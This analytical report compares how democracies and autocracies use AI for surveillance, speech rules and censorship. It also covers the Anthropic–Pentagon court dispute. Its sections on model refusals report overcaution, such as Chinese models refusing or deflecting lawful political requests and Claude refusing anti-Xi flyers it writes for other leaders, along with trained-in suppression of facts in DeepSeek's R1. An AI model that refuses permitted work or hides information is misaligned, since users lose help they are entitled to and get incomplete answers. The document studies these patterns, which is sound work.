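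| System | Country and regime type | Purpose | Main concern | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJOP | China (closed autocracy) | Policing in Xinjiang | Detention of Uyghurs, including on arbitrary grounds | Expanding |
| Sfera | Russia (electoral autocracy) | Paying for the Moscow metro by face recognition | Detention of protesters, sometimes before a protest | Expanding |
| Lavender | Israel (electoral democracy) | Identifying suspected militants in Gaza | Lethal strikes after very brief human checks | Reportedly out of use |
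| Flock Safety | United States (liberal democracy) | Reading licence plates | Weak control over who searches the data and why | Expanding |
| Face-recognition vans | United Kingdom (electoral democracy) | Finding suspects in public places | Wide police discretion and few specific rules | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands (liberal democracy) | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | Wrongly flagging more foreigners | Abandoned after bias tests |

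The researchers found the harmful features in both democracies and autocracies, though they had expected these features to differ greatly between regimes. They concluded that regime type could not fully account for them. This supports the critics' claim that a democratic label does not guarantee good practice.

Sania and colleagues deliberately set aside differences in scale, purpose and impact, and left the features that restrain abuse for later research, so their study does not show that the systems are equally harmful. Their method counts both a welfare trial that Amsterdam abandoned and a database used for mass detention as cases with enabling features. The study also cannot establish how common these features are, because it covers only six systems, chosen partly because enough was known about them in English.

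Even so, the features were not spread evenly. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, points out that information control and preemptive repression appeared in the Chinese and Russian systems, while safeguards that existed mainly on paper were more of a problem in the American and Israeli systems. A rule that officers ignore is a bad safeguard, but judges and journalists can still use it to hold them to account.

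Authorities in Moscow and the United States have both searched data that people provided for an unrelated purpose. Moscow introduced Sfera as a quicker way to pay for the metro. By 2022 the police had used it to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests, and many previous protesters reported being arrested ahead of large holidays. Feldstein reported in 2019 that the FBI and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had searched millions of driving-licence photographs without the drivers' knowledge or consent. Bernard notes more recent scrutiny of tools under development to help ICE choose whom to deport.

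As critics argue, the Russian and American agencies made a similar choice about data, but how they used the results is harder to compare. The Moscow police detained people for political activity, some before they had done anything. An ICE officer who uses a photograph to find someone with a deportation order is enforcing immigration law, but using it to find a critic of the agency would be much closer to what the Moscow police did. The number of searches alone would not distinguish between these uses.

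Flock Safety's network raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its cameras read licence plates in more than 6,000 American cities, and businesses and homeowners' associations own many of them. Police officers must enter a reason for each search, but investigators found that the reasons were often too vague for audits to be much use. Informal sharing between local users and the police also lets federal agencies get around state laws on licence-plate data. Sania and colleagues call the network fragmented, since Flock, the police and the cameras' owners can each pass responsibility to the others, and Flock cannot detect misuse by its customers. The problem here is that nobody is clearly in charge, unlike in China's system, where the danger comes from one authority controlling so much.

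Surveillance in democracies can also be secretive. Bernard reports that the researchers found more technical detail about Xinjiang's police database than about Flock's licence-plate reader, partly because private companies guard their designs.

In Britain, 13 police forces use vans that scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with images of wanted people. Independent researchers at the University of Essex found that officers had wide freedom to decide when using the vans was proportionate, and that procedures varied between deployments. An independent review that Feldstein cited in 2019 put the error rate of the Metropolitan Police's system at 81%, but that figure is too old to describe today's software. The vans intrude on people who are not suspected of anything, but the concerns raised about them are much less serious than those about Xinjiang, where cameras feed software designed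 to pick out Uyghurs by their appearance.

Lavender does not fit this contrast between how democracies and autocracies treat their citizens. The Israeli military used it to recommend targets in Gaza, and it is the only one of the six systems whose output led directly to killing. It had an error rate of about 10%, and some of its criteria were loose, such as changing phones or addresses every few months, which is common in a war. The military says that analysts check each target against international law. Investigative reports say that some analysts spent only 20 seconds on a target, confirming that it was a man. Wartime targeting differs from policing, so Lavender is not evidence that Israel treats its citizens as China does. But the people it selected could not vote out the government that held power over them, and elections did little to protect them.

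### Sales by companies in democracies

Democratic governments also affect surveillance abroad through the companies they allow to sell surveillance technology. In 2019, Feldstein found Chinese technology in 63 countries and American technology in 32. Huawei supplied at least 50 countries, while Japan's NEC, the largest non-Chinese supplier, supplied 14. By 2022, more than 80 countries used Chinese surveillance technology. The Chinese government often helped sellers, including through cheap loans to buyers such as Kenya, Laos and Uganda.

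Governments can buy surveillance technology from companies in both democracies and autocracies. In Saudi Arabia, China's Huawei has helped the government build "safe cities", Britain's BAE has sold it mass surveillance systems, Japan's NEC has supplied face-recognition cameras, and Google and Microsoft have run cloud servers. Pakistan bought an $18.5 million system for monitoring internet traffic from Sandvine, a Canadian company. European and American firms have also sold AI surveillance tools to China, some of which went to an organisation in Xinjiang.

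The record of companies in democracies looks worse when spyware is counted. Spyware breaks into a person's phone and copies messages, photographs and location data, so it can reveal far more about one dissident than a street camera can. Feldstein's index covers smart cities, face recognition, smart policing and social media monitoring, but not spyware. NSO Group and Candiru, the two spyware makers that the US government cut off from American technology in 2021, are Israeli. A ranking of exporters that included spyware might therefore put companies in democracies much closer to Chinese ones.

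Only three of the 23 American companies in the trade data, IBM, Microsoft and Google, had announced voluntary bans on exports of this kind, and the terms differed. American companies already tended to sell to mature democracies before the first ban in 2018, so the bans do not explain why China sells more to autocracies.

Some sellers do more than deliver equipment. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Feldstein cites, Huawei technicians helped officials in Uganda and Zambia intercept political opponents' communications and track their movements. This is direct evidence of abuse, whereas most export records show only that a sale took place.

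Governments that buy surveillance technology do not always get much for their money. After Lahore in Pakistan installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, total crime in the surrounding province of Punjab stayed level or rose over the next few years. A smart-city project in Kenya had barely started after 13 years, and people whom Feldstein interviewed in the Philippines described the government's Chinese equipment as "security theater". Exports of surveillance technology are therefore a poor guide to repression. The political scientist Sheena Greitens, whom Feldstein quotes, found almost no rigorous evidence on what Chinese surveillance platforms do outside China.

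### Records of targets and outcomes

To compare abuse, researchers would have to follow a sample of the people each system flagged and record why it flagged them, whether the police questioned or detained them, for how long, on what charge, and whether the match was correct. They would also need the total number of people scanned or searched to calculate rates, since a hundred wrongful detentions would be one in ten people if a system checked a thousand, but one in 100,000 if it checked ten million.

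Some records of police surveillance already exist. If American police had to enter a specific reason and case number for each licence-plate search, auditors could calculate what share of searches concerned stolen cars, immigration or protests. British forces could publish how many faces each van scanned, how many alerts were wrong and how many arrests led to charges. In China and Russia, researchers would have to rely more on leaked files, court records and interviews with former detainees. They could also use these kinds of source for democracies, so that democracies did not look worse just because they had better official records.

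The comparison should match countries of similar wealth that use similar tools, and count non-citizens and people abroad separately. A version of the weather study of Chinese protests for democracies, with domestic purchases included, would show whether police there also buy more surveillance technology in response to peaceful protest. The critics would have a strong case for equal abuse if democracies used these systems to detain peaceful opponents about as often as comparable autocracies did. If such detentions were rare among citizens but common among migrants or people under occupation, the defenders would be right about how democracies treat their voters but wrong to assume that everyone else has the same protection.

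## State rules on what AI systems may say

Democracies also have rules on what AI systems and online platforms may or must say, show or remove. Some critics of the frame conclude that China's censorship of chatbots is a stricter version of something every government does. Whether they are right depends on what the rules cover, especially whether they shield the government from criticism, and on how people can challenge a decision. It also depends on how the models behave, since developers may restrict them more or less than the law requires.

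### The rules in China, the US, the EU and Britain

China's main rules are the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which apply to AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. It also bans terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred and obscenity, which many democracies restrict too, and "fake and harmful information", which it does not define. A company that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model (for example by retraining it) and report to the authorities.

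In China, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The regulator also checks what the models say. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a campaign from April to July 2025 in which companies improved their software for blocking politically sensitive content. In January 2026, amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, one of the laws regulators use to punish violations, raised the maximum fines.

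The American rules are much narrower. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order, applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be ideologically neutral and truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty. A company can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing any ideological judgements it has built into the model, for example by sharing the model's standing instructions. If the company breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the company for removing the model. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to change their purchasing procedures.

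The order is less neutral than its principles, because the only dogma it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it lists critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, all subjects of lawful political argument. A company that sells the same model to agencies and the public may find it cheaper to change the model for everyone than to maintain two versions. The order could therefore affect what ordinary users read, even though it says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

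Legislators wrote the EU's Digital Services Act (2022) and Britain's Online Safety Act (2023) mainly for social media and search engines, so these laws cover chatbots only in part. Under the EU act, a platform can be liable for illegal content that it knows about and leaves up. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks, including those to elections, public debate and public health. The British act requires services to deal with illegal content and to protect children from some legal content, such as pornography. An early version would also have made large platforms address legal content that might harm adults, but the government dropped this requirement after critics said it threatened free speech.

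European and British authorities applied both laws more directly to AI in 2026. In January, after people had used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, the European Commission and the British regulator Ofcom each opened an investigation into X, the platform where the images appeared. The next month, the British government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots.

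| Rules | Speech covered | Criticism of the government | Who decides | Penalty | How to challenge a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 measures | Everything a public AI service generates | Covered if it threatens the socialist system, stability or the nation's image | The company, then regulators | Warnings, fines under other laws, suspension, prosecution | Complaints to the company or regulators; the measures name no appeal |
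| US order of 2025 | Answers from models that federal agencies buy | Not covered | The agency | Loss of the contract, cost of removing the model | Time to fix the problem; the order creates no right to sue |
| EU Digital Services Act | Illegal content; on the largest platforms, also wider risks | Not covered as such, but some national laws punish insults to politicians | The platform, then national regulators or the European Commission | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Complaint to the platform, outside dispute body, courts |
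| UK Online Safety Act | Illegal content; content harmful to children | Not covered as such | The platform, then Ofcom | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Complaint to the platform; companies can appeal to a tribunal |

Only the Chinese rules ban opposition to the political system itself. They also differ in what users can complain about. Article 18 lets users report a service that breaks the rules, which could get an answer removed, but it doesn't cover a service that refuses a lawful question. A Chinese company may be able to contest a penalty under general administrative law, but the court would have to apply the same ban.

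### What the models refuse to say

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese and English, usually 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the American models between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also tended to give more completely wrong answers, about 8% to 22% compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

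Some of the refusals could have causes other than the law, such as weaker technology or different training data. However, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which would be surprising if the Chinese models were just worse overall. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before the 2023 measures took effect, though its academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

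In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the place, which was China, a foreign democracy or an invented location. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the English requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 29% of those set in the invented place. The Chinese model Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it refused and directed the user to official channels.

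The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse help with organising people (60%) than help with expressing an opinion (33%). They refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. This fits a long-standing pattern in Chinese censorship, which tolerates some criticism but suppresses collective action. Bequelin similarly observes in The Ideas Letter that the authorities consistently refuse to tolerate independent organising. But the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone, which is more than this pattern would predict. A company has good reason to be overcautious if it faces punishment for allowing too much but not for allowing too little.

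Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models were especially likely to refuse harmful political requests, compared with equally harmful requests on other subjects. The difference between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for the political requests. But there were only eight models, and about a quarter of the possible ways of dividing them into two groups of four would have produced a difference at least as large, so this could easily be chance. The evidence that setting a request in China has an effect is much stronger, because it comes from the same models answering nearly identical requests set in different places.

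Counting refusals can also understate censorship. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about other countries was much smaller, partly because the models often deflected instead of refusing. For example, they recommended official channels or gave heavily qualified advice. They deflected in 23% of their answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

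Advocates of American leadership made this comparison before most of these results existed. In December 2024 the American Edge Project's *Democratic vs. Authoritarian AI Models* compared three Chinese models with three American ones and concluded that the American models were truthful and the Chinese ones censored. The testers asked a handful of questions, nearly all on subjects sensitive to Beijing, and reported neither scores nor how often they repeated each question. When a model refused or gave a vague answer, they rephrased the question. This gave the Chinese models more chances to say something damaging. Tencent's Hunyuan, for example, refused twice before claiming that nobody had died at Tiananmen. The brief also recommended light regulation and no unilateral limits on exporting American models, policies that would benefit the companies it praised.

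The later studies confirm the brief's claim that Chinese models censor these subjects. But the brief could not have found much slant in American models, because it barely checked for any.

### Training data, later training and filters

A model may refuse a question because of its training data, later training that taught it how to behave, or a separate filter on the service. A foreign company that downloads a Chinese model gets the effects of the training data and later training, but not the filter.

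A filter can remove an answer after the model has written it. The American Edge Project recorded Chinese chatbots doing this, including one that began to describe China's exports of surveillance technology and then erased the text. American services use filters too. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's web version shows an answer only if OpenAI's moderation software does not flag it. But that software looks for categories such as violence, sexual content and self-harm.

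Some of China's censorship is in the models themselves. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that DeepSeek's R1 still censored answers when they ran a downloaded copy on their own computers. They collected about 10,000 questions that R1 censored but three American models did not treat as unsafe. In 97% of these cases R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in the rest it refused. Because they selected the questions for this behaviour, the collection can't be used to estimate how often R1 censors.

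*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 99 heavily censored topics and found that when R1 reasoned before answering, it usually mentioned more of the sensitive terms in its reasoning than in its answer. This suggests that the information had remained in the training data and that later training taught the model to leave it out of its answers.

Later training can also undo such habits. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), Perplexity offered a version of R1 retrained on factual answers to the suppressed questions, which reduced its political refusals without destroying its ability to reason. But most people who use an app built on a Chinese model would not know that it needed retraining.

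Censorship also varies among Chinese products, so a developer's nationality is an imperfect guide to what its product will say. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that some Chinese models refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about foreign ones, but that Wenxiaoyan, a chatbot popular in China, showed no clear pattern of this kind. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China. Ten models treated these claims much like any other political topic, and some of the blocking came from the company providing the service rather than from the model.

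### Slant in Western models

American models can pick up Chinese propaganda without any order from Beijing. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of training text and found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that matched material from China's state-coordinated media. These made up 1.6% of the Chinese documents, but up to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

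Researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 extra training on 6,400 state-coordinated articles to test whether this would change its answers. When asked in Chinese, the retrained model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. After training on ten times as many articles, it described China as a democracy, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*.

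The researchers could not retrain the leading commercial models, so they tested them with the same questions in Chinese and English. Human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75% of comparisons. In a study of 37 countries, Waight and colleagues found that where the media were less free, the models described the government more favourably in the country's main language than in English. This cross-country result is only a correlation, but the Llama experiment shows one way it could come about.

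Western models also refuse some criticism of foreign rulers. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) asked ten models, eight of them American, for protest flyers and satirical poems about the authorities in ten places. (The board reviews Meta's content decisions.) On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries that punish such criticism, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and 14% of requests about five places that do not. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused every flyer against Xi Jinping but produced every one against Donald Trump and King Charles. The testers wrote in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applied, and had switched off the cloud companies' filters.

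Models from both Chinese and American developers showed this gap. DeepSeek's R1 refused 30% of requests about the restrictive countries and 4% of those about the others, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%, respectively. Liu and colleagues likewise found that American models refused 23% of requests set in China and almost none of those set elsewhere. But xAI's Grok 4 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and poems, so American developers can build models that treat all these rulers alike.

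The board could not determine the cause. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes explained that a flyer could put people at risk, and a developer might reasonably worry about a protester in Riyadh. Such caution would still help the Saudi government by making it harder for critics abroad to write about it. The models' explanations are poor evidence of the cause, since some models claimed never to criticise political leaders and then criticised American or British ones.

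Slant also affects opinions. When the models agreed to give one, they were more likely to say that people should support a government that permits criticism, but also more likely to advise against protesting where the government restricts criticism, usually citing the danger to protesters. Companies try to reduce political slant, and Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic gave Claude a score of 94% for even-handedness on the company's own test.

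Slant and a state-ordered ban can produce the same refusal, so it is often impossible to tell them apart from a single answer. They differ in what the developer may do next. Anthropic could retrain Claude to write flyers against Xi without asking any government. A Chinese company that did the same for its public chatbot could lose the right to offer it. A ban also applies to every competitor, whereas developers' own choices differ, as the results for Grok and Claude show. The American procurement order falls between the two, because the government uses its buying power to influence political content but leaves companies free to sell other models to everyone else.

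### Two questions in four legal systems

Suppose someone in China asks a chatbot what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, when the army killed pro-democracy protesters, and wants to post the answer on a large social media platform. A company would expect regulators to treat an accurate answer as a threat to stability, even though China's 2023 measures do not mention Tiananmen. The company would have to block the answer and might have to report the user. The user could complain to the company or the regulator, but both would be enforcing the ban.

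No American, EU or British rule forbids the accurate answer. A model sold to a US agency would arguably violate the order's truthfulness requirement by refusing to answer. If a platform in the EU removed the post, it would have to give a reason and consider a complaint. The user could then go to court or to an outside dispute body, whose decision would not bind the platform. In Britain the user could complain to the platform, and Ofcom could act if the platform's complaints system was inadequate, though it does not rule on individual posts.

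In 2021, White House officials pressed Facebook and other platforms to do more against posts that discouraged Covid vaccination, which could include posts claiming that the vaccines were riskier than the disease for healthy young men. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, later said the officials had also pushed for the removal of some humour and satire. No statute banned the posts, so there was no official decision to appeal against. Users could complain to the platform or sue the government. But in 2024 the Supreme Court refused to restrict officials' contacts with platforms, because the people and states that sued had not shown that these contacts were likely to cause them further harm.

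In the EU, a sceptical answer would usually be legal, but the largest platforms must reduce risks to public health, which gives them a reason to hide or demote such answers. The user would have the same remedies as for the Tiananmen post. In Britain, the answer would be legal unless the person posting it knew it was false and intended it to cause real harm. In China, the company would have to decide whether the answer was "fake and harmful", and would be safest repeating the government's position.

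### Vague rules and informal pressure

The vaccine example supports the critics' best argument, that democracies can suppress lawful dissent without banning it. A platform that faces a fine of 6% of its turnover for mishandling a vaguely defined risk may remove too much, for the same reason Chinese developers do. The EU act also relies on each country's definition of illegal speech, and German prosecutors have brought cases against people for insulting politicians. The Oversight Board notes that defamation is still a crime in 160 countries. An official's private phone call can be harder to challenge than a published ban because the user may never learn of it.

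Defenders reply that democratic rules are public, that people can appeal and campaign against them, and that users can choose another model. Public criticism has stopped some proposals. Third Way's *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race* recounts that the US Department of Homeland Security disbanded its new Disinformation Governance Board in 2022 after critics objected that the government should not decide what was true. Publication and appeal offer less protection against informal pressure, which produces few public rules or formal decisions to challenge.

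When Claude refuses a request, the user is still free to try Grok, and nobody in the US, the EU or Britain needs a government's permission to run an uncensored open-weight model. In China, Article 20 of the 2023 measures requires the authorities to act against foreign services that break the rules, and Pan and Xu report that China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. The measures do exempt companies and universities that use a model without offering it to the public.

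A choice of AI models is less useful to people who don't realise that a model has withheld information. They may get a plausible but false explanation, or a fluent answer that omits the main fact. The Oversight Board therefore wants AI companies to publish the requests they receive from governments, and to tell users when a law, a company policy or informal pressure has affected an answer.

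## Whether institutional checks restrain governments' use of AI

Defenders of a democratic lead mainly reply that democracies can find and undo abuses of AI. One can test this by asking whether someone exposed a given abuse, whether a judge or other independent body could rule on it, whether the government obeyed, and whether the change lasted or the practice returned under another law.

Correcting a government's abuse of AI requires exposure, independent judgement, compliance and lasting change. If each succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, only about 41% of abuses would be corrected. Researchers never see the abuses that stay secret, so a list of court victories makes correction look more reliable than it is.

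### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented recent test of these checks began as a contract negotiation. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

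That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

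On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to protect sensitive government systems from sabotage. He also raised the nearly opposite possibility of declaring the company essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

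Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to the military.

The department wrote its justification afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. In it, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. He also counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

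Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | Case in California | Case in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law Hegseth used | Section 3252, on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What Anthropic challenged | The designation, Trump's order and the ban on contractors' dealings | The designation |
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, with three judges |
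| Request to suspend the measures | Granted on 26 March | Refused on 8 April |
| Decision | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the government by 2 to 1, 25 September |
| Next step | Government said it would appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, 13 October |

### Why the courts disagreed

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. She found no evidence for the technical danger alleged in Michael's memorandum. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the department, it cannot see users' requests, change the model or shut it down. Anthropic's two restrictions existed only as terms in a contract. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The government's remaining claim was that the department could not trust Anthropic. Lin found this hard to reconcile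 with Michael's email and with the government's later talks about using the company's Mythos model.

Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had denied it a chance to respond before the punishment took effect. She also ruled that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under Section 3252, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary" and gives him no power to order a boycott. She rejected only one main claim, that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes her earlier March ruling, which called it "Orwellian" to brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government.

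The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the department on national security. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the 2018 act covers anyone who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that this meant hostile acts, but the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive, so the question became "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

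Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been concerned with deception and subversion, and wrote that the act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Differences between the two laws explain part of the conflict, but the courts also disagreed about free speech in essentially the same dispute. The majority's worry about unpredictability is a weak reason for singling out Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, but that is equally true of the models made by Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic's contract terms did set it apart, but the department could have avoided those terms by buying from another company.

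### How far the correction went

The government's actions became public quickly and in unusual detail. Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions on social media, and the lawsuit made private emails and the memorandum public. But the target was a wealthy company with good lawyers and a chief executive who publishes essays. A person whose location data an agency had bought would probably never find out, let alone obtain the agency's emails.

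The judges were independent enough to disagree with the government and with one another. Party does not fully explain their votes. Lin was appointed by President Biden and the two judges in the D.C. Circuit majority by Trump, but Henderson is also a Republican appointee. Deference is a more serious limit on the courts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference in how the department obtained AI during a war. If judges defer most in wartime, they restrain the government least when it has the strongest motive to use AI against people.

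Lin noted that the government had complied with her March injunction for more than five months. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. This is good evidence that a court order could still stop a measure the president had personally announced. However, the injunction did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other suppliers. The designation under the 2018 act also stayed in force, so the department could obey the injunction and still exclude Anthropic from some of its work.

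There has been no lasting change so far. After the September decision, Lin's ruling against Trump's order and the contractor ban remained in effect, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling gave the department a broader power than Anthropic thought Congress had granted. As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

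If the September decision stands, other companies may keep quiet. Anthropic told the court that American companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology trade association that joined a brief supporting Anthropic, fears that a law against foreign espionage has become a way to pressure suppliers. Both have an interest in the outcome, but the concern is reasonable. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it about the measures, and the company estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A smaller company facing similar pressure might have given in before a judge considered the case.

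### Why both sides claim the case

Defenders of the frame can point out that a company sued its own government during a war, won in one court and continued to criticise officials. In ruling for the company, Judge Lin wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", and the government obeyed her order while contesting it. A closed autocracy offers no such protection against its leaders, and nothing comparable happened after Chinese authorities halted Ant Group's share sale in 2020.

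Critics can point out that, in the same events, the restraint on an elected government came from a company's contract terms, since Congress had passed no equivalent limits. The government wanted to use AI without the two restrictions and tried to cripple the company that insisted on them. The restraint was also easy to get around. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge* that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment.

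Both courts ruled on what the government may do to a supplier that objects to the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, but neither decided whether the government may use AI that way. A promise to use AI lawfully protects people only as far as the law does, and Lin's ruling did not change surveillance law. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, argue that this law is inadequate in a brief supporting Anthropic, attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Agencies may buy data about Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain, and AI makes such data much more revealing.

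The government's side also has a democratic argument, since voters elect the president, who directs the armed forces, and did not elect Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions. A commander could reasonably reject that arrangement.

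But this argument supports changing suppliers, which Lin's ruling expressly allowed and Amodei had offered to help with. It does not justify stopping a military contractor from using Claude in unrelated work. The public also can't learn from it what the department would do with an unrestricted model. Elected leaders have a better claim than executives to set the limits, but that claim is hard to base on elections if voters don't know what the limits are.

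### Police use of face recognition

Courts have dealt more directly with surveillance in cases about the police. In December 2017, South Wales Police scanned shoppers' faces on a street in Cardiff where Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was walking. They scanned faces again the following March near a protest he attended. Bridges sued, lost in the High Court and won on appeal in August 2020.

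In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, the Court of Appeal found that the rules on facial recognition left too much to individual officers, who could decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The police had also done an inadequate privacy assessment and had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the court did not consider the scanning disproportionate, because it accepted that the benefits could outweigh a brief intrusion on each passer-by.

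The police did not appeal, and national guidance followed in 2022. The checks worked, in that the practice was exposed, a court ruled on it and the police complied. Yet the number of forces scanning crowds grew, because the ruling required better rules but not less surveillance. The government began consulting on a dedicated legal framework only in December 2025. The case is evidence that British courts can make the police explain and regulate what they do, but someone who thinks no police force should scan crowds would see little improvement.

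In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after face-recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a shop's security video. He sued, and under a 2024 settlement the city's police may not arrest someone based on a face-recognition match alone. The city also agreed to review earlier cases in which officers had used the software to get arrest warrants. But the settlement binds only Detroit, and the United States has no general federal law on police use of face recognition.

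The European Union tried to set limits in advance. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions for three purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

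A member state must pass its own law before its police can use an exception, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. In an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results.

These conditions are much stricter than the rules the court criticised in *Bridges*, but the act has large gaps. It does not apply to systems used only for national security, defence or military purposes. It also allows police to search recorded footage under looser conditions, although identifying everyone at a protest an hour later may deter people almost as much as doing it live.

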